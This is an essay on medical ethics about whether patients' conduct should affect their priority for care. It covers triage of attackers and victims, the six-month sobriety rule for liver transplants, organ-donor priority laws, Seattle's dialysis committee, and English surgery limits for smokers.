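Gold and Strous, psychiatrists at an Israeli hospital, ask in *Second thoughts about who is first* what could bring about such a "moral reset". They imagine a man running at a group of teenagers with a knife. Anyone may kill him if nothing else will save them. A minute later, he and the teenagers are all badly wounded, and because he is slightly worse off, the usual rule is to treat him first. According to The Jewish Star's *First aid triage*, Bin's answer was that a wounded enemy has surrendered and "no longer poses a threat". That explains why nobody may shoot him again, but it doesn't quite explain why he should be treated first. In another of McMahan's cases, a man has a woman's liver cut out and transplanted into himself. She may surely take it back, even though he is no longer attacking her.

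Gold and Strous give three reasons for treating victims first, each based on a different kind of justice:

- Retributive justice: someone who denies others' right to life forfeits priority, though not treatment.
- Distributive justice: society should share out scarce care by merit, and the victims have more merit than a man who has just attacked society.
- Corrective justice: the attacker took his victims' health and owes it back to them.

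The retributive reason is the weakest. *Second thoughts about 'second thoughts'* (2017), a reply in the same journal, accepts that terrorists deserve punishment but questions whether delaying life-saving care is an appropriate way to punish them. Delay would also punish the same crime unequally, since an attacker with a broken arm would lose almost nothing by waiting, while one with a torn artery could die. Gold and Strous add that lower priority might deter attacks, but they offer no evidence, and an attacker who expects the police to shoot him is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of slower medical care.

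The corrective reason is close to McMahan's. It lowers the attacker's priority only in relation to the people he injured, so he would keep his place ahead of a stranger with appendicitis. But it also applies to a bank robber or a careless driver, and Gold and Strous want to restrict the exception to deliberate mass violence against innocent people, such as a terrorist attack or a campus shooting. Since the robber also owes his victim her health, only the greater wickedness of terrorism can justify treating him differently from a terrorist. Their exception therefore depends on what the attacker deserves, even though one of the three reasons for it does not.

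The difference matters in the cases researchers have given to triage aids. The patients in the first and last rows of the table are equally ill.

| Patients | Medical need alone | Liability | Exception for terror-like violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber and the clerk he shot | No preference | Clerk | No preference |
| A gunman who fired into a crowd, and a victim in slightly less danger | Gunman | Victim | Victim |
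| A murderer who is ill by chance, and a kind man who caused his own illness | No preference | Murderer | No preference |

A medic could hold any of these views, and a single question about attackers and victims would not tell a researcher which.

### How much sicker can the attacker be?

Most of McMahan's examples involve patients with equal needs, whereas Gold and Strous want victims to go first even when the attacker is worse off, provided the victims' lives are also in danger. The size of the gap matters a great deal. These survival chances are invented:

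| | Attacker: treated first / second | Victim: treated first / second | How much more her survival must count for her to go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 70% / 30% | 75% / 40% | 1.1 times |
| Moderate gap | 80% / 40% | 90% / 70% | 2 times |
| Wide gap | 70% / 10% | 90% / 80% | 6 times |

In the near-tie case, waiting lowers the attacker's chance by 40 percentage points and the victim's by 35, so even a slight preference for the victim puts her first. In the wide-gap case, waiting lowers his chance by 60 points and hers by only 10. Someone who still treats her first must think that a point of her chance matters at least six times as much as a point of his.

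McMahan would let responsibility decide more than near ties. He writes that other things would have to be "very unequal" to outweigh it. He also imagines a case in which surgeons can divide the liver and save both patients, though each would have poorer prospects than with a whole one. If the driver hit the pedestrian on purpose, McMahan thinks it would not be unjust to give her the whole liver and let him die. The driver would lose his life to improve her chance of a long one, so the case is closer to the wide gap than the near tie. But if a reckless driver had injured only himself and was competing with a hepatitis patient, McMahan would divide the liver and perhaps give the hepatitis patient the larger part.

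The liability argument can justify treating a victim before a much more badly injured attacker, but only if the attacker did serious harm on purpose. Self-defence also has to be proportionate. Nobody may kill a man to avoid a broken wrist, and likewise a victim with a broken wrist should wait while surgeons save her attacker. Attackers differ in how responsible they are. In November 2015, two Palestinian boys stabbed a security guard at a tram stop, and +972 Magazine published a photograph of the guard. A child is less responsible than an adult, and so less liable, but a medic at the scene cannot work out by how much.

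The verdict on the divided liver is also much harder to accept than the one on equal needs. Many people who would give the pedestrian the only liver would hesitate to let a man die when both could live. People can favor the victim when needs are nearly equal without being willing to do that, and such near ties may not be rare. A method such as START sorts casualties into only four groups, so an attacker and his victim will often be in the same one.

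### Who attacked whom?

All of this assumes that medics know who the attacker is. Michael Ardagh, of Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand, called judging patients' worthiness in an emergency "a moral stab in a dark uncertainty", according to BioEdge's *Terrorism and triage*. Medics would rely on rumours about who did what, and on impressions of patients' dress and speech that might fit a stereotype.

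Gold and Strous reply that some cases are obvious, and they would apply their exception only when there is no doubt. Their example is a person who "by appearance belongs to one side of the conflict" and stabs people from the other side while shouting religious slogans. A medic who saw the stabbing would have good evidence, but one who arrived four minutes later might see a man with a bloody knife who looked as if he belonged to the attacker's side. He could be a passer-by who had taken the knife from the attacker. Cherlow's proviso that medics should go by severity when they can't tell who the attacker is doesn't help if they are confident but have identified the wrong person.

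Suppose the medics are only 80% sure which of two wounded people attacked the other. To justify treating the apparent victim first in the table's near tie, a victim's survival must now count 1.25 times as much as an attacker's instead of 1.1, and in the moderate gap 3.5 times instead of twice. In the wide gap, no weight is high enough. Treating the apparent victim first has an 80% chance of raising the real victim's chance of survival by 10 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 60, and giving a victim's survival more weight also makes the mistake worse. The medics would have to be at least 86% sure before any weight could justify it. Liability may justify treating the victim first across a wide gap in a philosopher's example, where the facts are certain, but at a crime scene it can seldom do more than settle a near tie.

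### The doctor and the judge

Ziv told +972 Magazine that a doctor is "not a judge, not an executioner, nor a policeman". The Israeli Medical Association's *IMA in Times of War* similarly says that doctors should provide care according to need and that the state will punish terrorists under the rule of law.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants triage to punish. It is a weaker reply to McMahan, because he isn't proposing a punishment, and convicting the attacker next year can't give the victim back her place in the operating theatre. Gold and Strous also argue, rightly, that choosing which patient to treat first is always a value judgement, even when doctors go by severity. But a profession can make the judgement behind severity in advance and apply it to everybody, whereas a judgement of liability requires someone to decide what a particular patient did. A medic would have to do this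 in minutes, without hearing the patient, and nobody could reverse her decision if he died.

A police officer makes a similar judgement when he shoots an attacker, but he does it because waiting would let the attack continue, and he has usually seen the threat himself. The medic often hasn't seen it, and she has another basis for choosing.

### Treating the enemy's wounded

Liability is even harder to apply in war. McMahan rejects the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other simply because each poses a threat. He argues that it matters whose cause is just. A medic who applied this to triage would first have to decide which side was in the right, and nearly every medic would choose her own. Each army would then treat the other's wounded last and believe it was justified. Additional Protocol I rules this out by forbidding any distinction based on the causes for which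 the parties fight.

An army that treats captured enemies by need can hope for the same when its own soldiers are captured, which makes neutrality easier to sustain. Gold and Strous object that terrorists will not reciprocate. Yahya Sinwar, who was instrumental in the October 2023 attacks, had life-saving brain surgery in an Israeli hospital in 2004, according to the page that carries Brody's *Should Israeli hospitals treat Hamas terrorists?*. Brody finds it hard to justify giving an enemy like Hamas resources that an Israeli citizen needs at that moment. The hope of fair treatment in return is therefore a weak reason for neutrality towards such groups. Article 3 of the First Geneva Convention does not depend on that hope, since it obliges each side in a civil war to care for the wounded whatever the other side does.

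Neutrality also protects medical staff, particularly where they come from both sides of a conflict. According to the Israeli Medical Association, members of Israel's Scientific Academy warned in October 2023 that pressure groups were demanding the suspension of Arab medical workers over unfounded accusations of supporting terrorism, and that some of these workers were afraid to come to work. If an Arab paramedic treats a wounded attacker first under a rule of severity, she can justify the decision by his wounds, whereas a rule that let her weigh his guilt would force her to defend her opinion of him.

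## How have liver transplant programmes treated patients who drank?

Since the early 1980s, doctors have had to decide whether patients who drank should get liver transplants. For much of that time, most American programmes applied the six-month rule, listing these patients for a transplant only after six months without alcohol. Doctors defended the rule on medical grounds, but the evidence for those grounds turned out to be weak. Some programmes still use the rule.

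### How six months became the standard

Before 1983, surgeons rarely gave livers to people who drank. That year, a conference at the US National Institutes of Health accepted alcohol-related disease as a reason for a transplant if doctors judged the patient likely to abstain afterwards, according to Anantharaju and Van Thiel (2003), in *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease*. A 1984 paper in the journal Hepatology proposed "verified abstinence for 6 months or longer" as a test of this. *Why the 6-Month Sobriety Rule for Liver Transplantation Is Being Abandoned*, a history from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, describes how little evidence there was for the test. Researchers pointed to two patients whose removed livers were still inflamed, and to three others who hadn't stopped drinking before surgery and drank again after it.

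Hospitals at first required very different periods of abstinence before a transplant, from two months to two years. In Allen v. Mansour (1986), a man who had been sober for seven months sued the state of Michigan, which required two years. The court found two years excessive and arbitrary, and ruled that his insurance must authorise the transplant. When the agency that ran Medicare agreed to pay for transplants for patients who drank in 1991, it recommended only a "significant" period of abstinence.

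By the mid-1990s most programmes required patients who drank to stay sober for six months before being listed for a transplant. A 1997 survey found that 85% of US programmes had this rule. In the same year, AASLD and the American Society of Transplant Physicians endorsed it as reasonable, for two reasons. A liver inflamed by recent drinking sometimes recovers once the drinking stops, so a patient who waits may not need a transplant. A patient who stays sober for six months was also supposed to be more likely to stay sober afterwards.

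The original reason for the rule was probably the hope that the liver would recover. *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis* traces the rule to this hope, and *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease (ARLD)* describes how the rule became a proxy for predicting future drinking. The rule could then apply to more patients, because the hope of recovery justifies waiting only while recovery is possible, but a doctor can worry about relapse in any patient who has ever drunk heavily.

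The rule never became national policy in the United States. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages the waiting list, left an absolute six-month requirement out of its 1996 listing criteria. It considered formalising the rule but never took final action, according to Salon. Insurers still often enforced it. In 2017, 24 state programmes of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, required patients to document a period of sobriety before paying for a transplant, and 14 did not. AASLD cites a court case, Neal v. Christopher & Banks, as upholding the rule.

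### Patients who could not wait

The six-month waiting rule was hardest on people with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, a sudden inflammation of the liver. Doctors treat it with steroids, but about 70% of patients who don't respond die within six months, so the rule effectively denied most of them a transplant.

In 2011, Philippe Mathurin and colleagues reported on seven centres in France and Belgium that had stopped making some of these patients wait. The centres gave transplants to 26 people who had not responded to steroids, usually within nine days of listing. Six months later, 77% of them were alive, compared with 23% of 26 similar patients who had no transplant. Three of the transplant patients had started drinking again after about two years, two of them daily, but none had damaged the new liver enough to impair its function.

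The centres had chosen patients who were having a first episode of liver failure and had a supportive family, no severe psychiatric disorder and a commitment to lifelong abstinence. Only about 2% of people with severe alcohol-related hepatitis met these conditions. The study also compared transplant with no transplant, whereas a committee with one liver has to compare the drinker with the next person on the list.

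Louvet, Labreuche and colleagues (2022) came closer to that comparison in *Early liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis not responding to medical treatment*. In 19 French and Belgian hospitals, they followed patients who received livers early and patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) who had first abstained for at least six months.

| | Early transplant | Transplant after at least six months' abstinence |
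|---|---|---|
| Patients | 68 | 93 |
| Any drinking within two years | 34% | 25% |
| Heavy drinking within two years | 22% | 5% |
| Alive after two years | 90% | 88% |

The team had decided in advance to call early transplants no worse for relapse only if it could rule out a gap of ten percentage points or more. The observed gap was about nine points, but the true gap could have been as high as 21, so the trial did not meet that standard. Mega and colleagues (2026), in *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation*, nevertheless describe relapse rates after early transplants as comparable to those under the rule, which is more than this trial established. The difference in heavy drinking, which Louvet and colleagues defined as at least 30 grams of alcohol a day for women and 40 for men, is much clearer.

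This finding is the best evidence for the six-month rule, but it isn't conclusive, because the trial didn't assign patients at random and the two groups had different forms of liver disease. Survival after two years was about the same in both groups, but that may be too soon for drinking to destroy a new liver. Brian Lee, who led a large US study, told Salon that patients with and without six months of sobriety had similar survival for five years, but those without it did slightly worse after ten.

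Other results mostly favour early transplants, though several of the studies are small. *Three-year Results of a Pilot Program in Early Liver Transplantation* found that 23.5% of early patients in a US programme drank again, compared with 29.2% of those who had waited. Harmful drinking was more common in the early group (23.5% against 11.5%), but that group had only 17 patients, so its figure represents four people. A larger American study, of 147 early patients at 12 centres, found that 84% were alive after three years. KFF Health News' *6 Months to Live or Die* reported in 2021 that about 20% of patients at Johns Hopkins had returned to drinking a year after surgery, whether or not they had waited.

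Newer studies concern the sickest patients. *Outcomes for Early Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease* (2025) found that how long they had abstained made no significant difference to relapse or survival. Hung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of Liver Transplantation Without Alcohol Abstinence in Alcohol-Associated Hepatitis*, looked back at 34 very ill patients in one Taiwanese hospital. About half were alive after five years, whether or not they had stopped drinking before surgery. However, only six had abstained for more than six months. Most of those still drinking had received part of a liver from a living donor, usually a spouse or close relative, which does not reduce the supply of livers for others on a waiting list.

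### What six months of sobriety predicts

Some studies link longer abstinence to less relapse, but a review of 22 studies found its length a poor predictor of relapse. *Advances and Controversies in Acute Alcohol-Related Hepatitis* reports that no particular length of abstinence guarantees sobriety. Some research suggests that sobriety becomes reliable only after about five years, and very few people with liver failure could survive that long.

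AASLD gives figures from a study that used months of sobriety to predict whether patients would drink at all within 18 months of a transplant. At one cut-off, short abstinence correctly flagged 80% of those who drank, but cleared only 40% of those who didn't. Suppose a hospital applied that cut-off to 100 patients, 25 of whom would drink again:

| | Would drink again | Would stay sober |
|---|---|---|
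| Hospital makes them wait | 20 | 45 |
| Hospital lists them now | 5 | 30 |

Of the 65 patients who have to wait, 45 would have stayed sober. Their risk of drinking is 31%, compared with 25% for the whole group and 14% for the patients listed immediately. So abstinence helps predict who will drink, but far too weakly to decide which patient should be left without a liver. The cut-off also counts a single drink as a failure, although heavy drinking and an early return to drinking cause most of the harm.

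Waiting to see whether a patient recovers makes more sense when the liver is failing slowly and the patient stopped drinking last month than when treatment has already failed. Louvet and colleagues selected 102 patients of the second kind for an early transplant. Seven improved without one, and 22 died before or during surgery. For such patients, waiting is much more likely to end in death than to make an operation unnecessary.

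Nearly all the early patients in these studies had first passed a demanding assessment of their family support, mental health and attitude to alcohol, so the studies don't show that programmes can safely give a liver to anyone who drinks. They suggest that a fixed wait adds little to such an assessment, except perhaps as a guard against heavy drinking.

### Would the rule stand if it predicted nothing?

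Suppose researchers proved that six months of sobriety didn't predict whether a liver would recover or a patient would relapse. A committee that had used the rule for medical reasons would drop it. If a committee still made drinkers wait, it would probably be because it thought they should have to earn a place, which would make the wait a penalty.

Asking how programmes treated patients who drank is more useful than asking doctors about their motives, because one rule can serve several motives. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* lists the hope of recovery and the fear of relapse alongside concerns about fairness to other patients when a disease is "self-inflicted". A doctor who hoped the liver would heal, another who feared a relapse and a third who thought drinkers less deserving could all vote for the six-month rule. They never had to agree on which reason justified it, which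 may help explain why programmes kept the rule after the evidence stopped supporting it.

Sometimes people stated the moral reason openly. Chelsea Oesterle was 24 when she arrived at an Illinois hospital with liver failure in 2013. Staff told her to go to rehab, although she was too ill to leave the hospital. Her mother told Salon that one doctor asked why she thought her daughter deserved a liver more than someone else. No hospital put Oesterle on a transplant waiting list, and she died after six weeks.

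A committee that cares only about prognosis should treat equal risks alike, whatever causes them. Yet AASLD notes that programmes accepted higher rates of recurring disease in patients with autoimmune hepatitis and, before modern drugs, in those with hepatitis C, while drinkers did as well as other recipients or better. In the 2025 study of very sick patients, better-educated people had more than twice the risk of relapse. A single study shouldn't set policy, but even if the result held up, it is hard to imagine a hospital requiring six months of abstinence from patients because they had degrees.

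A rule based on prognosis should also give way to better evidence about the patient. In the American Society of Transplantation's *Additional Q&A from January 15, 2026 PSECOP Ethics Webinar* (2026), Joshua Sumner, a social worker at a US transplant programme, says that people who return to significant drinking after a transplant are not eligible for a second one. The medical case for this is good, since the patient has already damaged one new liver or put it at risk. But the case would be much weaker if the patient then stayed sober for ten years, and a programme that still refused him would seem to be punishing him.

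A rule isn't necessarily wrong because it acts as a penalty. Moss and Siegler, who wanted drinkers to have lower priority, openly based their argument on patients' responsibility, so they could keep their policy even if abstinence predicted nothing. But the six-month rule is a poor penalty even for someone who shares their view. It is hardest on people who fall ill fastest, and they aren't necessarily the most to blame. A man who has drunk for thirty years can complete the wait if his liver is failing slowly, but a woman of 24 with sudden hepatitis probably can't.

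Many patients also get no warning. Mega and colleagues describe a British study of 799 people who died of alcohol-related liver disease. More than half were diagnosed only in the last six months of their lives or not at all, although the typical patient had been admitted to hospital five times in the previous five years. Doctors had repeatedly missed chances to warn them, so it would be unfair to count the delay against the patients.

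### Can a committee look only forward?

*Blaming the Patient*, a recent article in *Bioethics*, argues that responsibility still shapes many programmes' decisions after they have dropped the six-month rule. It rejects using past drinking even as a tie-breaker and proposes that committees consider urgency, expected benefit, engagement in treatment, reliability in follow-up care and social support. These factors all concern what is likely to happen next, and the article argues that committees can assess them more openly than blame. Patients would also have less reason to hide a relapse. Sumner, who interviews such patients, calls their incentive to lie "overpowering".

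The proposal would remove the most direct form of blame, but some of its criteria could bring blame back. A man whose drinking has driven away his wife and children will score badly for social support. That may be a sound prediction, because someone who lives alone has nobody to notice a relapse, but he loses his place partly because of how he behaved. The article also recommends policies that "reward engagement in care". A committee that counts engagement because it improves survival is making a prediction, but one that rewards the patient's effort is judging merit again.

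Mega and colleagues argue that, in practice, ideas about who deserves a liver can reappear as forecasts that a patient will miss appointments or "drink the graft away". As one remedy, a committee that has been turning people down as bad risks can check its forecasts against what happened to similar patients whom other centres accepted.

When two patients are equal on every medical criterion, Hu and Primc (2023), in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker*, prefer to decide by waiting time, though they admit that this also raises problems of fairness. The six-month rule would add another. If waiting time is counted from when a patient joins the list, a drinker who had to abstain before joining would lose ties to people who fell ill on the same day but didn't have to abstain, even though the tiebreaker doesn't consider blame.

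### Would donors object?

Some doctors have defended the rule because they fear that people will stop donating organs if they see livers going to drinkers. Accepting drinkers could then cause more deaths than it prevented. This argument doesn't depend on drinkers' prognosis or on a wish to penalise them. Moss and Siegler shared the fear in 1991, and Louvet and colleagues found that some experts still had it three decades later.

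There is little evidence that the fear of putting donors off is justified. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* cites a survey in which the public objected less to early transplants for carefully selected patients than doctors had expected. People's answers may not match whether they donate, but they count against the assumption of widespread hostility. Alcohol-related disease now accounts for about 40% of US liver transplants, up from between 12% and 19% before 2011, so the policy that was supposed to put donors off is already in place.

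Even if some donors did object, hospitals would have to decide whether to give in to them. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease* argues that excluding drinkers to please the public would base policy on a distorted image, such as that of the drunk driver. Sumner's programme already faces a similar choice on a small scale, when some living donors offer part of their liver to a stranger but specify that it mustn't go to someone with an alcohol problem. The programme turns them away, even though this means losing a usable organ, because it worries that if it accepted them, other donors would want to choose by race or sex.

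### Where the rule stands now

American practice has changed a great deal but is not uniform. According to Louvet and colleagues, the share of US centres performing early transplants rose from 27% in 2015 to 51% in 2018. Mitchell, Herrick-Reynolds and colleagues surveyed 143 centres for *Transplant Center Attitudes Toward Early Liver Transplant for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease* (2023), and all 56 that replied said they would evaluate patients for an early transplant. Centres that oppose the practice may have been less likely to reply, and a centre may evaluate a patient and still turn her down.

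To list a patient, Ohio State University still generally requires six months of abstinence, or three months of abstinence together with at least three months of addiction treatment. *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post‐Transplant Alcohol Relapse* explains that the centre makes exceptions for urgent patients at low risk of relapse if a blood test finds no trace of recent drinking. At an American Society of Transplantation webinar in January 2026, someone asked how to start a discussion about abandoning the rule.

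In Canada, the families of two patients challenged the transplant criteria in court. Under the six-month rule, Ontario refused to list a man named Selkirk for a transplant, and he died in 2010. In 2017 the province's transplant agency, Trillium Gift of Life Network, began a pilot that assessed each patient's risk of relapse individually and provided addiction treatment. The other patient, Williams, met neither the six-month rule nor the pilot's criteria, and died in 2019. Selkirk's wife and Williams's mother argued that the criteria were discriminatory and violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

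Ontario made the pilot permanent in November 2020, according to the Canadian Donation and Transplantation Research Program's *Transplant Listing and Allocation* (2022). In 2021 the Ontario Superior Court held that the pilot's criteria were constitutional, but it didn't rule on the old requirement of six months' abstinence. Patients who failed the new criteria could still qualify by meeting that requirement. A panellist from Toronto said in 2026 that her programme assesses everyone with alcohol-related liver disease through the same process and gives them all addiction care after surgery.

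British Columbia began allowing early transplants in 2019 for selected patients who would not otherwise live long, according to *Alcohol Relapse and Adverse Outcomes in Early Versus Routine Liver Transplant* (Hemy, Fetz and Jayakumar, 2024). By then, the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs was pursuing a complaint that David Dennis had brought before his death. The Union argued that the rule discriminated against Indigenous people, whose higher rates of alcohol problems it attributed to colonialism and racism. The case was still open in June 2021.

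France was the first to start an early transplant programme, in 2005, and the share of French centres taking part rose from 35% in 2011 to 88% in 2018. When Louvet and colleagues compared countries in 2022, Germany required a committee of specialists to approve each early transplant. Mega and colleagues report that European centres no longer require a fixed period of abstinence, though practice varies widely.

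Between 1987 and 1994, at least one major British centre considered patients who had abstained since a doctor first told them to stop drinking, according to *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease* (1997), a commentary on the centre's results. The centre never relied on a fixed period of abstinence. It at least judged patients by what they did after a warning.

### A liver in Iowa but not in Kansas

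Brian Gorzney was 50 and drinking up to a dozen drinks a day when he developed severe alcohol-related hepatitis in February 2020. His family took him to the University of Kansas Health System, where they told staff that he had always held steady jobs, had never been caught driving drunk and had coached his daughters' softball teams. The hospital had an expedited route for patients at low risk of relapse, but its committee turned him down. The University of Iowa accepted him and wrote that it would normally recommend six months of abstinence but that he wouldn't live that long. He received a new liver within 24 hours of joining the transplant list and was still sober more than a year and a half later.

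The family's evidence shows how hard it is to separate prognosis from merit. A steady job and a supportive family may predict sobriety, but coaching softball is the sort of thing people mention to show that someone is a good man. A committee could be persuaded by such evidence without knowing whether it was responding to the patient's prognosis or his character.

Gorzney's experience fits a wider pattern. *A survey estimate of academic liver transplant teams' selection practices* reports "impressive variability" in how psychiatrists and psychologists at 14 academic centres said their teams would handle difficult cases. AASLD reports that transplant and listing patterns for alcohol-related hepatitis have differed up to eightfold between US regions. UNOS's detailed national rules for who gets the next liver apply only to people already on the list, and each centre decides whom to add.

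Doctors can also exclude patients before any committee meets by not referring them. Mega and colleagues think stigma has the most effect at these early stages, where staff have the most discretion. They cite research in which women with alcohol-related liver disease were less likely than men to be listed for a transplant, and a study in which psychosocial assessments influenced listing more than the severity of liver failure.

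Each American centre has in effect decided for itself how much drinking should count. Lee objects that this makes a patient's life depend on the attitudes of local doctors, and sees value in a national policy. David Klassen, the chief medical officer of UNOS, agreed that the six-month rule was arbitrary but wanted centres to keep making the decision.

Klassen's position has some merit. If UNOS had made the rule binding in the 1990s, when 85% of programmes already followed it, American centres could not have run the pilots that helped to discredit it, and Iowa would have had to refuse Gorzney too. But Gorzney benefited from the centres' freedom to decide only because his relatives spent days reading studies and phoning hospitals, and could take him to three hospitals in three states. An equally ill patient without such help would have died in Kansas.

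## Where have other health systems counted conduct, and where have they refused?

Doctors defended the six-month rule for liver transplants on medical grounds, so they didn't have to say that drinkers deserved livers less. Some governments and hospitals have counted conduct more openly. Israel, Singapore and the United States move people up or down organ waiting lists depending on whether they have donated organs or agreed to. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose dialysis patients partly by their standing in the community. Other systems have refused to count conduct at all.

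### Priority for people who donate

Israel had one of the lowest organ donation rates in the developed world when its parliament passed the Organ Transplantation Law in 2008. Slides from Sheba Medical Center list two aims for the law, to encourage donation after death and to penalise "free riding", which means accepting organs while being unwilling to give them. Since April 2012 the law has given patients extra points at three levels, which *Points mean prizes* describes:

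| Priority | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Maximum | People who gave an organ to a stranger while alive, or whose family agreed to donate a close relative's organs after death |
| Regular | People who have registered as donors, normally at least three years before joining the waiting list |
| Second | People with a close relative who has registered |

Under *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*, priority points break ties between patients with similar medical need. Stoler, Kessler and colleagues (2016) report in *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority* that 30% of transplant patients in 2014 and 32% in 2015 got their organs because of their priority, so such ties must be common.

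The second level makes more sense as an incentive for families. It is hard to justify as a reward, because the patient has done nothing to earn it. A man whose sister signed a donor card moves ahead of an only child with no living parents, though neither patient has signed anything.

The incentive persuaded people to register. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* summarises a study of the effect, *Incentivizing Organ Donor Registrations with Organ Allocation Priority* (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2017). More people joined the register after the law, and more still joined before a deadline after which newcomers would have to wait for priority. Registrations then fell, so some people who registered before the deadline had probably signed up earlier than they would have otherwise.

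Registering as a donor in Israel doesn't guarantee donation, because the family makes the final decision. The 2016 study covered 2,244 adults who died between 1998 and 2015 and could have donated. Families agreed in 45.0% of cases before the main publicity campaign in late 2010 and in 55.1% afterwards. The share of registered donors among these deaths also rose, from 5.7% to 11.2%, but that explains only about two of the ten percentage points by which consent increased. Most of the increase came from the families of people who had never registered, and agreeing gave those families maximum priority if they needed a transplant themselves.

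The law's effect on the supply of organs is less clear. Israel averaged 9.0 deceased donors per million people a year from 2006 to 2010 and 9.2 from 2011 to 2015. Stoler and colleagues point out that other things changed too, including a fall in road deaths, and think the rate would have dropped without the law. They may be right, but comparing one country before and after a publicity campaign cannot prove it.

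The law also has a loophole, because officials can check whether someone registered but not whether he intends to donate. He can register, collect the points and tell his family to refuse consent when the time comes. Consent from the families of registered donors fell from 91.3% to 87.0% after the campaign, which might reflect such cases, although a drop of that size could easily be chance. Kessler and Roth ran an experiment based on the loophole and gave their conclusion in the title, *Loopholes undermine donation*.

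*Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* defends the points against Berzon, who argued that only medical need should count and that people who missed the publicity might lose out. It concedes that Israel still doesn't have enough organs.

Singapore instead penalises people who refuse to donate organs. The *Human Organ Transplant Act 1987* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1987) presumes that adult citizens and permanent residents agree to donate unless they register an objection. Anyone who objects ranks behind everyone who hasn't, but only for the organ they refused to give, so refusing to donate corneas doesn't lower a person's priority for a kidney. People who withdraw their objection regain equal priority after two years. The opt-out form, on the National Organ Transplant Unit's *Organ donation forms* page, includes a warning about this for people to read before they sign.

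Someone who has never thought about donation keeps full priority for an organ in Singapore but loses ties in Israel. Singapore's rule is kinder to people who missed the publicity. As written, it is harsher to those who object, since the Act makes no exception for an objector who is much sicker than the next patient. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Human Organ Transplant Act* (2007) counted only about 25,500 non-Muslim objectors, or 1% of the people the scheme could cover. That doesn't show that the penalty deters people from objecting, because few people opt out of anything that requires a form. Chile later combined presumed consent with a similar penalty.

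American policy rewards living organ donation, which is much harder to fake. Under the national transplant network's rules (OPTN, 2024), a person who has given a kidney or part of a liver, lung, pancreas or bowel gets four extra points if she later needs a kidney. Candidates earn one point for each year of waiting, so her donation counts as much as four years on the list. Patients who are almost impossible to match get more points, with 24.4 for a patient whose immune system would reject 98% of donors' kidneys and 202.1 for one who would reject nearly all of them. Under the 2020 rules (OPTN, 2020), past donors also had their own priority group for the best kidneys, fifth in line behind four groups of patients who are very hard to match.

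The network gives past donors the four points because it thinks it owes them something. Compensation for a lost kidney can't be the whole reason, since a liver donor gets the same points and still has both kidneys. Nor is the priority mainly an incentive. An earlier OPTN proposal to clarify it described more living donation as "neither the intent nor a goal". British officials appear to agree that past donors are owed something. In the first nine months of 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant gave special priority to nine patients, five of them because they had once donated a kidney.

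These rules all count a patient's contribution, not his character or whether he caused his own kidney failure. But when organs are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves others down. The Israeli slides openly list both the reward and the penalty as aims of the same law.

### Seattle's dialysis committee

In 1962 Swedish Hospital in Seattle had three dialysis machines and far more patients with kidney failure than it could treat. Doctors first ruled out anyone medically unsuitable. The hospital then asked a committee of seven, including a minister, a lawyer, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, to choose among the rest. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *The evolution of medical ethics committees*, the committee's criteria included marital status, net worth, occupation and potential to contribute to society.

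Life magazine published an article about the committee that November, and many readers were appalled. According to Proto (2020), the committee's approach favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. In 1968 the UCLA Law Review called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau was a writer who lived alone in a cabin and went to jail over an unpaid tax. Belding Scribner, the doctor whose invention had made long-term dialysis possible, defended the committee as a reasonable answer to an almost impossible problem.

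The members were trying to judge patients' value to society, but they could mostly see only how conventional the patients' lives were. A patient also had no way to know, ten years before his kidneys failed, that marrying and saving money might get him onto a dialysis machine. Holding a steady job doesn't affect the supply of dialysis, whereas signing a donor card in Israel can add to the supply of organs.

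The committee ended more because of money than because of a moral verdict against it. Machines became cheaper, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Committees of this kind, in Seattle and elsewhere, then no longer needed to ration treatment. The outcry probably helped persuade Congress to pay. Nobody knows how long the hospital would have kept its criteria if the machines had stayed scarce.

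### Surgery for smokers and patients with obesity

England has no national rule that smokers must wait longer for surgery, but some local health bodies have made their own rules. In September 2016 the Vale of York Clinical Commissioning Group, which paid for hospital care around York, planned to delay non-urgent operations by up to a year for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and by up to six months for smokers. Patients could shorten the wait by losing a tenth of their weight or giving up smoking for eight weeks. NHS England, the national body, had the group pause the plan. That year the Royal College of Surgeons found that about a third of England's commissioning groups had some limit of this kind.

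The groups gave medical reasons, which are good in the case of smoking. Smokers' wounds heal more slowly and become infected more often, and quitting several weeks before an operation lowers the risk. The medical case is weaker for obesity. Obesity raises the risk of complications, but many patients with obesity still get great relief from a new hip or knee, and it is hard to lose weight when a joint is too painful to walk on.

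The Vale of York plan didn't fit its own medical rationale. Giving up smoking would make surgery safer, but a smoker who didn't give up would wait six months and then have the same operation at the same risk, or a slightly higher one. The delay could help him only if the threat of it made him stop. Otherwise it saved money for a while, or worked as a penalty. Two groups in Hertfordshire announced a stricter rule in 2017, under which smokers had to stop and patients with obesity had to lose weight before routine surgery, with no fixed end to the wait. This fits the medical argument better, since nobody has the riskier operation, but it leaves patients who try and fail without surgery.

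By contrast, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the national health service on treatments, told doctors in 2022 not to exclude people with arthritis from referral for a joint replacement because they smoke or are overweight. The government abolished the commissioning groups that year, but some of the regional boards that replaced them kept weight limits for joint surgery.

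### Vaccination and the last intensive care bed

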